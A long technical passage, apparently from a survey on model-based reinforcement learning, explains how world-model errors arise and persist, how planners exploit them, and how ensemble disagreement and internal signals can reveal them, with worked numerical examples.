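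Noise can leave an agent with a lasting pessimistic error even if nothing in the environment changes. Suppose a robot has a grasp that works 60 per cent of the time and tries a new one that works 80 per cent of the time. The new grasp has a 4 per cent chance of failing on both of its first two attempts. If the robot then estimates the new grasp's success rate at zero and always uses the grasp with the higher estimate, it will never try the new one again. An overestimate from a lucky start gets corrected, because the robot keeps using the grasp and its estimate falls to the true rate. Economists know this from the "bandit" problem, named after slot machines, in which an agent can reasonably stop testing an option because further tests can reduce its reward, and so keep a false belief about that option.

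### A bonus for neglected actions

Dyna-Q+ attacks the pessimistic error directly. For each state and action, it counts n, the number of time steps since the agent last tried that action there in reality. The update for Q then uses

r + κ√n

in place of the reward r, where κ is a small constant. Sutton also let the agent take untried actions in its hypothetical steps, with the starting assumption that they earn nothing and lead nowhere. Planning can then carry the bonus back from a neglected gate to the states from which the agent could set out for it.

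In the gate example, an agent that tries the gate and finds it shut needs 27 steps to reach the goal, so according to its model, the attempt reduces its return from 0.46 to 0.26. The bonus arrives on the sixth step, where the discount is 0.77, so it must be about 0.26 to offset the loss of 0.20. With κ = 0.01 and no other bonuses, the bonus reaches that size after about 670 steps without trying the gate. The agent then tries it, even if its model predicts that the gate is shut.

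If the gate never opens, the agent still repeats the 11-step detour about every 670 steps. Sutton saw a similar loss in the shortcut maze, where, before the shortcut opened, Dyna-Q+ earned reward slightly more slowly than it could have. He noted that Dyna-Q+ must eventually do worse than Dyna-Q− in a world that never changes, and he suggested a further learning process to adjust the constant to how changeable the environment is. The count also depends on the agent returning to exactly the same state, as it does in a small maze. A robot with a camera hardly ever receives the same image twice, so it would need a way to decide which situations to treat as the same.

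The algorithm that Li and Yang analyse uses optimism for a similar purpose. It keeps a set of models that fit the data nearly as well as the best one, with an allowance for misspecification, and acts on the model in the set that predicts the highest return. If that prediction is wrong, acting on it produces data that reveal the error.

### Feedback that hides what an action does

An agent can also fail to learn the effect of an action that it takes at every step. Let x be how far a balancing robot leans from upright, and let u be the push from its motor. The true dynamics are

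x′ = 1.2x + u + noise

so without a push the lean grows by 20 per cent per step. A rival model has

x′ = 0.85x + 0.5u + noise

in which the lean dies away by itself and the motor is half as strong. The log comes from a controller that always sets u = −0.7x. Substituting this rule into both models gives

truth: 1.2x − 0.7x = 0.5x

rival: 0.85x − 0.35x = 0.5x

The two models predict the same next lean, with the same noise, at every step of the log. Their predictions also match over any number of steps if the controller keeps the same rule, so ten times as much data collected under that rule would fit both models equally well.

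The rival model's predictions diverge from the truth if the controller stops pushing. From x = 1, with u = 0 and no noise, the rival predicts a lean of 0.85¹⁰ = 0.20 after ten steps, but the true lean is 1.2¹⁰ = 6.2. An engineer who trusted the rival could switch off the motor to save power, and the robot would fall over.

The truth and the rival are observationally equivalent, and the rival is not the only such model. Any model x′ = ax + bu fits the log equally well if

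a − 0.7b = 0.5

This is one equation with two unknowns, so the solution depends on the training procedure. A slight penalty on large coefficients, a common choice, would give a = 0.34 and b = −0.23. With these values, the model predicts that the motor pushes the robot the wrong way, yet it fits the log as well as the true coefficients do.

Control engineers call this problem a lack of identifiability under feedback. A parameter is identifiable if no other value would give the same distribution of data. Here the push u is always proportional to the lean x, so you can't tell from the log how much each contributed to the next lean.

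Feedback does not always have this effect. Suppose the motor can push no harder than 1. At a lean of 3 the controller commands −2.1 but the motor delivers only −1, so the true result is 3.6 − 1 = 2.6, while the rival predicts 2.55 − 0.5 = 2.05. A log with enough such steps would separate the two. A controller that reacts one step late would also separate them, because noise makes the current lean differ from the earlier one that set the push. Changing the controller's rule partway through, or adding deliberate variations to its output, would work too. The log is least informative when the controller is smooth, prompt and unvarying, even though these qualities are good engineering.

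### What the operator saw and the log omits

In the balancing example the log contains everything that determined the action. Logs from human operators often do not. Suppose a person drives a delivery robot through a yard that is wet on half of all days. She can see the ground, and she drives slowly on wet days and fast on dry ones. The log records the speed of each trip and whether the robot skidded, but not the state of the ground. The true chances of a skid are as follows:

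| | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Wet day | 20% | 28% |
| Dry day | 2% | 2% |
| Average over all days | 11% | 15% |

Suppose an agent drives slowly on every wet day and fast on every dry one, and the car skids on 20 per cent of the slow trips and 2 per cent of the fast ones. A model fitted to the log of these trips predicts that slowing down makes skids ten times as likely, although driving slowly is safer overall. Road wetness is a confounder, because it influences both the agent's speed and the chance of a skid. Logging more trips of this kind would make the wrong estimate more precise without correcting it.

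If the robot then drives itself with this model, it always goes fast. It skids on 15 per cent of trips instead of the predicted 2 per cent, so its experience corrects the model's optimistic error about fast driving. But 15 per cent is still lower than the 20 per cent the model predicts for slow driving, so the robot keeps going fast. Because it never drives slowly, it never corrects the pessimistic error that the same hidden influence caused, and never finds out that it would skid on only 11 per cent of slow trips.

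Recording the ground's condition would remove the confounding, but the log would still have no fast trips on wet days and no slow trips on dry ones. Yu and colleagues therefore treat coverage of actions as a separate condition. They add that for models that learn from videos of people, even resetting the environment to the same starting point would not identify the effect of an action, because the actions inferred from the images may be wrong.

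### Beliefs that confirm themselves

Economists have studied the same loop for decades, with people and firms in place of robots. One of their concepts describes the agent at the gate exactly. A self-confirming equilibrium, which Esponda and Pouzo credit to Fudenberg and Levine (1993) among others, is a policy together with a belief about the environment. For a single agent it has two conditions:

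1. The policy is optimal if the belief is true.
2. The belief gives the correct distribution of outcomes for every action that the policy takes with positive probability.

Nothing restricts the belief about other actions. Taking the 16-step route while the model has the gate shut meets both conditions.

The balancing robot can also be in such an equilibrium. Suppose the penalty at each step is 1.61x² + u², which grows with both leaning and pushing. Under the rival model, the rule with the lowest total penalty is exactly u = −0.7x, the rule that produced the log. From x = 1 and without noise, the rival model predicts a total penalty of 2.80, which matches the true total. The agent will never see a failed prediction and has no reason to change its rule. Under the true dynamics, the best rule is u = −0.87x, with a total penalty of 2.66. The agent's penalty is only about 5 per cent higher, but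 using the same model to decide whether the motor can be off would be disastrous.

A self-confirming belief is correct about the outcomes of the actions the agent takes. If the model class excludes the truth, even that may be impossible, and Esponda and Pouzo introduced the Berk-Nash equilibrium for this case. The agent's policy must still be optimal given its belief, but the belief only has to be the best fit to the data that the policy generates. The agent may therefore believe only in the models in its class with the smallest divergence from the truth, averaged over the actions its policy takes.

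Their worked example is a seller who can charge one of two prices. At a price of 2, she sells 34 units on average and earns 68. At a price of 10, she sells 2 units on average and earns 20. She assumes that average sales equal a − b × price, and she is sure that a is between 33 and 40 and b is between 3 and 3.5. The line through the two true points has a = 42 and b = 4, so her model class excludes it.

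If she always charges 2, the closest line in her class has a = 40 and b = 3. It matches her sales of 34 exactly, but it also predicts 10 sales at a price of 10, for revenue of 100, so she raises the price. If she always charges 10, every line that fits predicts at least 26 sales at a price of 2, for revenue above 50, so she lowers the price. The only equilibrium is a mixture in which she charges 10 one time in 36 and believes that a = 40 and b = 3.33.

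| Price | Predicted sales | True average sales | Predicted takings | True average takings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3 | 34 | 66.7 | 68 |
| 10 | 6.7 | 2 | 66.7 | 20 |

With equal predicted takings she is content to mix the prices. She charges both of them again and again, and she stays wrong about both. Her average takings are

(35 × 68 + 1 × 20) / 36 = 66.7

which is exactly what her model predicts. This is no coincidence, since the value of b that fits best is the one at which the errors in takings cancel out on average. If she compared only her overall income with the forecast, she would find nothing wrong, although her prediction for the high price is more than three times the true sales.

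Esponda and Pouzo's later paper extends the definition to Markov decision processes, the setting of most reinforcement learning, where actions also change the state. The divergence is then weighted by how often, in the long run, the policy visits each state and takes each action in the true environment. One of their examples is a worker who doesn't realise that firms fire more people when new jobs are hard to find. She looks for work mostly in bad times, becomes too pessimistic about her chances, and accepts wages that are too low. Like the slipping robot, she leaves a relevant variable out of the state, but in her case the policy also affects how often she meets the bad conditions.

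Learning can settle at these equilibria, but it may not settle at all. In the earlier paper, Esponda and Pouzo prove that if behaviour settles down, it settles on a Berk-Nash equilibrium. The later paper's result for patient agents covers only steady states in which the agent believes it has nothing left to learn. Neither theorem is about neural networks, whose training may also stop at a model that isn't the best in its class.

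The theory also shows that experimentation can correct only some errors. In another example from the later paper, a firm never charges its high price because it is sure that nobody would pay it. This is a Berk-Nash equilibrium, but it fails a stricter definition that requires beliefs to hold up when the agent occasionally tries every action. The seller with the wrong line already charges both prices, so her equilibrium meets the stricter definition. She would need a wider class of models to predict sales correctly at both prices.

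## What does planning do to a model's errors?

A model that is slightly wrong about single steps can be badly wrong about the plan an agent chooses with it. Errors compound along a rollout because each prediction starts from the one before. Searching for the best plan also tends to select plans whose errors make them look better than they are. This can mislead the agent even if the model's errors average out to zero.

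### How errors grow along a rollout

Suppose a model misplaces a robot by 1 centimetre at each step, always in the same direction. What happens to that centimetre afterwards depends on the dynamics. On open floor the errors add up, so after 50 steps the predicted position is 50 centimetres out. If a guide rail removes a tenth of any displacement at each step, the total never exceeds 10 centimetres. If the dynamics are unstable and enlarge any displacement by a tenth at each step, the error after 50 steps is

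0.01 × (1.1⁵⁰ − 1) / 0.1 = 11.6 metres

This arithmetic assumes that every step adds the same 1 centimetre of new error. In a learned model, the new error usually grows along the rollout, because the model was trained only on recorded states. Once a predicted state falls outside the region those states cover, the network has to extrapolate, and its next prediction may be even further outside.

*Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) shows how a small flaw in a model can spread. In one version of Shooter, a simple video game, a ship fires at three targets whose bullseyes move from side to side. The model predicts the next image from the current one alone, which doesn't show which way a bullseye is moving. It could predict every other pixel perfectly, but the errors around the bullseyes compounded during rollouts and soon made the rollouts useless for planning.

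Planning worked much better when Talvitie trained the model on its own mistakes. The procedure runs the same actions in the game and the model, then trains the model to predict the game's next state from the model's own, possibly wrong, current state. *Back on Track* (2026) does something similar for a planner that corrects a robot's usual policy. Its training starts with single steps and gradually exposes the model to its own errors over longer rollouts.

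Success can drop on longer tasks because the planner scores predictions badly, rather than because the model's errors compound. In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), a planner reached 94 per cent of goals at an offset of 25 but only 26 per cent at an offset of 100. With the same model but a different measure of distance to the goal, it reached 98 per cent at both offsets, so the model's predictions had been good enough for the longer task.

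### Why the best-looking plan is overrated

Suppose an agent compares 1,000 equally good plans, and the model's estimate of each plan's return has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation s. If the agent picked a plan at random, the model's estimate would be right on average. But the agent picks the plan with the highest estimate, which is the one with the largest positive error because the plans are equally good. On average, the model overestimates that plan's return by about 3.2s.

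The overestimate grows slowly with the number of plans, averaging 1.5s for 10 plans, 2.5s for 100 and 4.9s for a million. Economists call a similar effect in auctions the winner's curse, because the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the prize.

Real plans differ in quality, which reduces the problem. If their true values are also normally distributed, with standard deviation v, the best-looking of 1,000 plans is overrated on average by

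3.24 × s² / √(v² + s²)

The table compares that plan with an average one.

| Spread of true values, v | Predicted advantage | True advantage | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2s | 0 | 3.2s |
| s | 4.6s | 2.3s | 2.3s |
| 2s | 7.2s | 5.8s | 1.4s |

Planning with an imperfect model can still help. When the plans' true values vary as much as the model's errors in predicting them, the chosen plan is well above average, though only half of its predicted advantage is real. The problem is worse on long tasks because errors compound, which increases their spread, s.

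These figures assume that errors are typically the same size for every plan, but in practice errors are larger where the model has less data. Suppose 990 of the plans stay within the support and their errors have a standard deviation of 1, while the other 10 leave it and theirs have a standard deviation of 5. If all 1,000 plans are equally good, one of those 10 will have the highest estimate about 95 per cent of the time. *Towards Safe World Models* warns of this effect, in which optimisation favours plans with the most optimistic estimates and the weakest evidence. Some methods therefore subtract a penalty from the estimates of uncertain plans.

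Similar plans also have correlated errors. A thousand slight variations on one route share most of their errors, so searching them has less chance than the formula implies of finding one that the model overrates by luck. But if the shared error favors the route, the model will overrate the whole group.

### An agent that found a flaw in its own model

The classic example comes from Ha and Schmidhuber's *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018). They trained a world model on recordings of random play in a game where monsters throw fireballs at the player, then trained a controller entirely inside the model. The game's score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving it.

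In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that stopped the monsters in the model from firing during some rollouts. If a fireball began to form, the controller's movements made it vanish, a trick that does not work in the real game. The controller could also read the model's hidden state, which made such flaws easier to find.

Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy was to make the model more random. A setting called the temperature controls how widely the model samples from its predicted distribution of next states. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each one in the real game:

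| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the model was almost deterministic and its monsters never fired. The controller therefore scored nearly the maximum in the model, but in the game it did no better than a random policy, which scores 210. Higher temperatures made the model's flaws harder to exploit, but too much randomness made the model too hard to learn from. Scores also varied widely between trials, with a standard deviation of 556 for the best result in the game.

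Scores in the model fell steadily as the temperature rose, so anyone using them to choose the temperature would have picked 0.10, which performed worst in the actual game.

### How wrong a value can be

The original simulation lemma limits the error in a policy's predicted value by using the model's largest error for any state and action, rather than its average error on logged behaviour. Measure the model's error by total-variation distance, the share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states. If a grasp succeeds 70 per cent of the time and the model predicts 60 per cent, the distance is 0.10. Let δ be the largest such distance anywhere. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model predicts them correctly, the original lemma is

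|predicted value − true value| ≤ γδ / (1 − γ)²

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, proved a stricter limit:

|predicted value − true value| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ))

If the predicted rewards can also be wrong by up to ε, the numerator of the last fraction becomes 1 − ε. At γ = 0.99, where no policy can be worth more than 100, the two limits compare as follows:

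| Largest error δ | Original limit | Lobel and Parr's limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.05 | 495 | 83.2 |

The original limit of 495 is useless because two values between 0 and 100 can't differ by more than 100. It is so high because the usual proof lets the model misplace another share δ of the total probability at every step, so at δ = 0.01 the misplaced share reaches 200 per cent after 200 steps. Lobel and Parr instead track the probability still in the right place. At least a share 1 − δ of it stays there at each step, so at least 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent, remains after 200 steps.

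A two-state example shows that no tighter limit is possible without further assumptions. A machine earns 1 per step while it runs and nothing after it breaks down. In reality it never breaks down, but the model gives it a 1 per cent chance of doing so at each step. With γ = 0.99, the true value is 100 and the predicted value is 50.3, so the error exactly equals the limit. If the machine does break down at that rate and the model omits breakdowns, the predicted value is too high by the same amount.

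An agent that acts on the model can lose up to twice this limit, because the model may underestimate the value of the best policy by the full limit and overestimate the value of the policy the agent chooses by the same amount.

### Why a reversed ranking is almost unavoidable

A planner only has to rank policies, so it still picks the right one if its model overestimates every policy's return by 10. Conversely, accurate predictions don't ensure good choices. Wei and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found a model's accuracy often did not correlate with the return its agent earned.

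Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, built their theory on rankings. Write J(π) for the true return of policy π, and Ĵ(π) for the return the model predicts. They call the model exploitable if the available policies include two, π₁ and π₂, for which

Ĵ(π₁) > Ĵ(π₂) but J(π₁) < J(π₂)

A model is exploitable in this sense, for a given environment and set of policies, if it ranks two of the policies in the wrong order, whether or not an agent ever acts on that ranking.

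Their main result is that such a pair exists whenever three conditions hold:

- **The set of policies contains an open subset.** At least one policy in the set must come with all of its small variations, so that the agent can nudge the probability of each action slightly in any direction.
- **Neither the model nor the environment is trivial.** A trivial one gives every policy the same return.
- **The model and the environment are not equivalent.** Equivalent ones rank all the policies in the same order.

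The first condition holds for the set of all policies that depend only on the current state, the set of policies within any fixed margin of the best, and the set of nearly deterministic policies. Restricting an agent to sensible behaviour therefore doesn't rule out reversals.

The idea of the proof is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a warehouse robot's policy includes a probability of taking the short aisle and a probability of slowing down at corners. In the model, raising either probability by 0.01 adds 0.01 to the return. In reality, the short aisle adds 0.01 but slowing down adds 0.02. The model is right that both changes help. Now raise the probability of the short aisle by 0.03 and lower that of slowing down by 0.02:

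model: 0.03 − 0.02 = +0.01

reality: 0.03 − 0.04 = −0.01

The model prefers the new policy, but the old one is better.

The predicted return and the true return generally each have a direction of steepest increase at each policy. If the two directions differ anywhere in the open subset, some small step raises one return and lowers the other, which produces a reversed pair. If the directions match throughout the subset, they match for all policies, because returns are smooth enough functions of the policy. The model and the environment would then rank every policy in the same order, which would make them equivalent, and the third condition excludes that.

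A small set of policies can be exempt from the theorem. Bhamidipaty and colleagues describe a task with three policies. One earns the full reward in every state, another earns nothing in any state, and the third always falls between them, so no model of the transitions can change their order. They did not find a general rule for which finite sets are exempt, and they doubt that a simple one exists.

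### How far ahead an agent can safely plan

Tiny reversals may not matter, so Bhamidipaty and colleagues also define a version with a tolerance ε. A model is ε-exploitable if it predicts a return more than ε higher for one policy when the true return is more than ε higher for the other. The model's errors on the two policies must then add up to more than 2ε, so at least one must exceed ε. This is impossible if Lobel and Parr's limit is no larger than ε.

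Solving for the point at which the limit equals ε gives the safe horizon:

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

It applies to the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter. As long as 1/(1 − γ) is no greater than H, no reversal larger than ε can occur. With a tolerance of 1, the most that a single step can earn, the formula reduces to

H = 1 + 1/√δ

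The safe horizon is 11 steps when the largest error δ is 0.01 and about 33 when δ is 0.001, so a model ten times as accurate allows planning only about three times as far ahead. An effective horizon of 100 steps (γ = 0.99) would need a δ of about 0.0001.

These horizons are hard to use as a practical test because δ is the largest error over all states and actions, including those the agent has never tried, where a log can't rule out errors. If a model treats a single open gate as shut, δ is 1 however accurate the model is elsewhere, and the safe horizon at a tolerance of 1 is two steps.

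The formula gives a worst-case limit, so planning beyond the safe horizon doesn't always cause trouble. Bhamidipaty and colleagues computed the largest reversal for several small examples at γ = 0.9, where returns can't exceed 10. One model with δ = 0.81 had a largest reversal of 0.66, far below the guaranteed limit of 8.79. Another model had a smaller δ of 0.64 but a largest reversal of 4.35. The size of the error alone is therefore a poor guide to how much harm a particular model can do.

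The theorem also doesn't establish how large a reversal is. For example, a reversal exists among policies within 0.1 of the true best, but it can reduce the true value by at most 0.1. The proof covers only finite sets of states and actions, so it would have to be extended to apply to a robot with continuous positions. It doesn't show that a planner would ever find the reversed pair.

### Whether a planner finds the flaw

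The same model error can mislead one planner but not another. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of searching for actions that reach a goal. Gradient-based planning starts with random actions and repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that most reduces the predicted distance to the goal. The cross-entropy method samples many action sequences, keeps the best, samples new sequences around them, and repeats.

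On 50 unseen maze trajectories, the model's predicted final distance to the goal fell as gradient-based planning went on, but the true distance, measured in a simulator, did not, so the gap between them grew. The cross-entropy method left practically no gap.

Agrawal and colleagues suggest that following gradients leads the search more smoothly out of the region covered by the training data, and that the predicted distance has many false low points where the search can get stuck. They ran the planner's actions in the simulator and retrained the model on the true outcomes, but this did not improve gradient-based planning. They did improve it by slightly altering recorded states and actions in the direction that most increased the model's error, and training the model to still predict the original outcome. With this training, gradient-based planning matched or beat the cross-entropy method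 in a tenth of the time. The altered examples contain no new observations of the environment, so the gain probably came from smoothing the model.

However, gradients are not always the problem. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) tested a planner that uses gradients to improve a plan under safety constraints. On two simulated navigation tasks, the planner started from the best of a small sample of plans. It broke the constraints less often than two sampling planners that drew 128 times as many plans, but the difference was not statistically significant. It was much less safe without the sampled start, so the starting point seems to matter as well as the search method.

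Younger's planner can also certify that no small change would improve its plan without breaking a constraint, but only for the planning problem as the model defines it.

Limiting the search reduces how much a planner exploits the model's errors but doesn't eliminate the problem. The planner in *Back on Track* samples actions close to those of the robot's usual policy, because implausible actions take the model away from its training data. This may also exclude a better plan that differs from the usual policy.

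### Rewards for states that cannot occur

A wrong model may predict states that never occur in the environment, and the agent still has to assign them a reward. In the game Shooter, the agent loses 1 point for each shot and gains 10 for hitting a target, or 20 for a bullseye. Each hit produces an explosion. Talvitie gave the model too narrow a view around each pixel to predict the explosion's shape, so its rollouts contained malformed explosions that never occur in the real game.

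A reward function trained on real images has no data on such explosions. Even one that is right about every real image doesn't help, because it can assign any reward to an impossible one. Talvitie's hand-written reward function recognised only proper explosions, so in a rollout it penalised the agent for firing but often gave no reward for the hit, and planning failed. In this case the error made a good plan look bad, so a wrong model can mislead an agent without overrating any plan.

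Talvitie's remedy was to run the same actions in the game and in the model, and to train the reward function to give each predicted image the game's reward at that step. The reward function then gave a malformed explosion the points for a hit. When Talvitie also trained the dynamics on the model's own rollouts, planning did about as well as with a perfect model, although the predicted images were still wrong. The return depends on whether the rewards along a rollout are right, an idea related to value equivalence.

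The same problem affects recent latent models. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* used a trained network to estimate how far a predicted latent state was from the goal. This was the best measure tested when the model was accurate. With a less accurate published model, the predicted states drifted away from any the encoder produces from real images, and the planner succeeded only 34 per cent of the time. A simpler measure, based on the position decoded from the latent state, raised the success rate to 70 per cent with the same model.

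## Can the model's own uncertainty reveal that it is wrong?

Planning does the most damage where a model has little data, so it helps to know which predictions are unreliable before acting on them. Engineers usually estimate this from ensemble disagreement, the spread among the predictions of separately trained models. Disagreement can indicate that data are missing, but models that are wrong for the same reason will agree with one another.

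### How to measure disagreement

Liu, Peng and colleagues, in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, use a typical version. Alongside a Dreamer world model they train K small networks, each of which predicts the encoder's output for the next image from the current latent state s and action a. If fₖ is the prediction of network k and f̄ is the average prediction, the disagreement is

u(s, a) = Σ ‖fₖ(s, a) − f̄(s, a)‖² / (K − 1)

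This is the sample variance. If five networks predict that a robot will stop after 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1 metres, the disagreement is 0.005. If they predict 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 metres, it is 0.625, although the average prediction is 2 metres in both cases.

The networks start from different random weights. Training moves them towards the same answer where there are plenty of data, but they tend to keep some of their initial differences where there are none. Noise in the environment doesn't cause lasting disagreement. With enough mornings in the log, every network would learn that the commuter's last traffic light is red 40 per cent of the time.

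Liu and colleagues reward their agent for visiting places where disagreement is high, and they discard rollouts in which too many steps have unusually high disagreement. In a driving simulator, their agent earned a reward of 476 per episode after 100,000 steps, compared with 375 for the standard Dreamer agent. Its crash intensity was also higher, at 3,064 compared with 2,449.

### Why wrong models can agree

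Take data from the curve y = x², with x spread evenly between 0 and 1 and random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The model class contains only straight lines. With unlimited data, the best-fitting line is

y = x − 1/6

At x = 2, this line predicts 1.83, but the true value is 4, so the error is about 2.2. If we fit a line to each of many fresh samples of 10,000 points, the lines' predictions at x = 2 have a standard deviation of only 0.007, about 1/300 of the error.

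| Points per fit | Spread of predictions at x = 2 | Typical error at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.07 | 2.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.007 | 2.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0007 | 2.2 |

More data make every line approach the same wrong line. The average squared error of a prediction splits into three parts:

noise + (average prediction − truth)² + variance of the predictions

At x = 2 with 10,000 points, these are 0.01, 4.69 and 0.00005. Disagreement estimates only the last part. *A Posterior-Predictive Variance Decomposition for Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (2026), a paper on forecasting wind power, adds a similar bias term to the usual sum of noise and disagreement. The paper doesn't estimate this term because it is hard to quantify in practice, and warns that a misspecified model can be unreliable without showing high uncertainty.

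Many ensembles also estimate the noise, and they count some of the misfit as noise. Between 0 and 1 the best line misses the curve by up to 0.17, so fitting the noise level along with the line would give a standard deviation of 0.125 instead of 0.1. *JUCAL* (2026), which presents a method for calibrating classifiers, describes this effect for ensembles whose model class is too narrow. *Position* (2025) shows it with neural networks on synthetic data. In a region with almost no noise, where regularisation had kept the networks from fitting the true function, the ensemble overestimated the noise while its members disagreed little. Even the inflated noise estimate is far too small at x = 2, where the error is 17 times the reported standard deviation.

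More flexible networks would help here, because they could fit the curve between 0 and 1 and would probably disagree at x = 2, where the data don't determine their predictions. But they don't help if their input lacks a variable that affects the outcome. Suppose an engineer trains an ensemble for the slipping warehouse robot on position alone, without the wetness of the floor, and gives each member its own log of 1,000 days. Most members would estimate the chance of nine or more slips in ten tiles at between 0.8 and 1.4 per cent. They would agree closely, although the true chance is 50 per cent.

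In the other form of misspecification, the data cannot separate rival models, so disagreement depends on how the engineer sets up training. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves this for linear models trained by gradient descent. Training changes the weights only in directions that the data cover, so the weights keep their random starting values in every other direction.

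The balancing robot's log has this problem, because any model x′ = ax + bu of its lean x and push u fits if a − 0.7b = 0.5. Suppose an engineer trains many such models from random starting weights and uses each to predict the next lean after a lean of 1 with the motor off. The true answer is 1.2, but the models predict 0.34 on average. If the starting weights have a standard deviation of 0.1, the predictions have a standard deviation of only 0.06, which suggests that the answer is nearly certain. With the same log but a standard deviation of 1 in the starting weights, the predictions' standard deviation rises to 0.57. A slight penalty on large weights would remove the disagreement, because every model would end at the same wrong coefficients.

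### An earlier signal from a single model

An agent with only one model can compare several estimates of the same state's value. In *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021), Filos, Vértes and colleagues take the first estimate directly from the value function. For the second, they run the model forward one step and add the predicted reward to the discounted value of the predicted state. They get further estimates by running the model forward two steps, three steps and so on. The standard deviation of all these estimates is the model-value inconsistency.

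In the earlier delivery example, the value function assigned a value of 7 to a position two steps from the reward, while the model implied 9. The estimates from zero, one and two steps are 7, 9 and 9, so the inconsistency is 0.9. This inconsistency measure extends the Bellman gap to several steps, and Filos and colleagues interpret it as a sign that the agent lacks experience of the state.

They tested this in a five-by-five grid, leaving one corner out of the training data. The inconsistency was higher at that corner than in the cells the agent had visited. In five video games with computer-generated levels, it was low on the training levels and higher on new ones. Training on more levels reduced the inconsistency on new levels, where the agent's scores also rose.

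The signal also helped agents explore. In one test, a simulated walker received no reward until it was walking fairly well. Dreamer scored 80 out of 1,000. Planning with the average of the value estimates scored 210, and adding a bonus for inconsistency raised that to 330. An ensemble of separate value functions scored 280 with a similar bonus. Each figure is an average over only three runs.

The inconsistency has the same limits as the Bellman check. When the agent in the maze wrongly treats the open gate as shut, its value estimate at the start is 0.46 however many steps the model runs, so the inconsistency is zero. Filos and colleagues did not train their agents to minimise the inconsistency. They say that training both the model and the value function on real data avoids solutions that are consistent but useless. Dreamer offers less of this protection because it trains its value function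 only on the model's rollouts, which tends to reduce the inconsistency whether or not the model is right.

### Signals that predicted errors across 200 tasks

*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) provides the broadest evidence in favour of internal signals. Hansen and Wang define a hallucination as a rollout that looks plausible but departs from the true dynamics. They collected 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks, trained a 350-million-parameter world model on 200 of them, and held out the other ten.

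They compute three signals that need neither labels nor extra training:

- The round-trip signal decodes a predicted latent state into an image, encodes the image again, and measures how far the result is from the original prediction. A latent state that doesn't match any image the encoder handles well will change on the way.
- The instability signal uses the way the model generates a prediction, which is to start from random noise and refine it in several steps. It measures how much the estimated result still moves in the later steps.
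- The seed signal repeats the generation from different random noise and measures how much the results vary. Unlike ensemble disagreement, it can also be high for an event that really is random.

All three signals rise when a lot is moving, so Hansen and Wang divided each one by the average change in the latent state per step. They compared the signals with the real outcomes of about 9,000 held-out 24-frame sequences, scoring each rollout by how much closer its images came to the real ones than a baseline that repeats the last frame. Higher signals went with worse rollouts, and each signal's rank correlation with the score was about 0.80 in magnitude, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no relationship.

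They also tested whether the signals could identify tasks on which the model ignored its actions. To find these tasks, they shuffled the actions among recorded sequences and measured how much the one-step prediction error grew, since a model that uses its actions should predict worse with the wrong ones. They counted the actions as ignored if the error with shuffled actions was less than 1.1 times the original error. This measure is a grounding check because it uses recorded outcomes, whereas the three signals are internal.

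The next table gives each signal's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen success. Guessing scores 0.5. A rollout counts as a failure if it is no better than repeating the last frame.

| Signal | Ignored actions | Failed rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Round trip | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Instability | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Seed | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Scene motion alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |
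| Number of training frames | 0.596 | 0.534 |

The three signals were clearly better than scene motion at finding ignored actions. But for failed rollouts, motion alone did almost as well, and slightly better than the round trip. This may be because repeating the last frame is hard to beat in a nearly still scene, and dividing a signal by a small amount of motion makes it large. Part of the 0.80 correlation may therefore reflect how much moves in each task rather than how well the model has learned it.

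Hansen and Wang then used the round-trip signal to choose what data to collect. The agent generated candidate rollouts in the model, and carried out the actions from the one with the highest signal. They fine-tuned the model on 50 such episodes for each of 20 tasks, including the ten new ones, and did the same with data from other sources. The results for the new tasks were as follows:

| Source of new data | Image quality against repeating the last frame | Error ratio with shuffled actions | Planning score |
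|---|---|---|---|
| None | −12.5 dB | 1.29 | 0.276 |
| Taking no action | +0.7 dB | 1.55 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +2.7 dB | 2.00 | 0.228 |
| High round-trip signal | +3.0 dB | 2.00 | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | +2.8 dB | 2.04 | 0.362 |
| Human play | +3.9 dB | 2.42 | 0.362 |

Acting at random, without any planning, scored 0.118. Data chosen by the signal improved planning more than random data did, although image quality was nearly the same with either. The planning scores come from three episodes per task, so small differences may be chance. On ten tasks the model had already seen, data chosen by the signal gave a score of 0.332, compared with 0.316 for data from episodes in which the agent did nothing.

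### A detector trained on real transitions

*MEND* adds a separate network to a finished world model. The network trains on real pairs of consecutive latent states, with random noise added to the second state in each pair. It learns which way to move the noisy state to make it a likely successor of the first. *MEND* then checks a prediction by running the same network on it, and a large suggested movement is a sign that the predicted state could not have followed the one before it.

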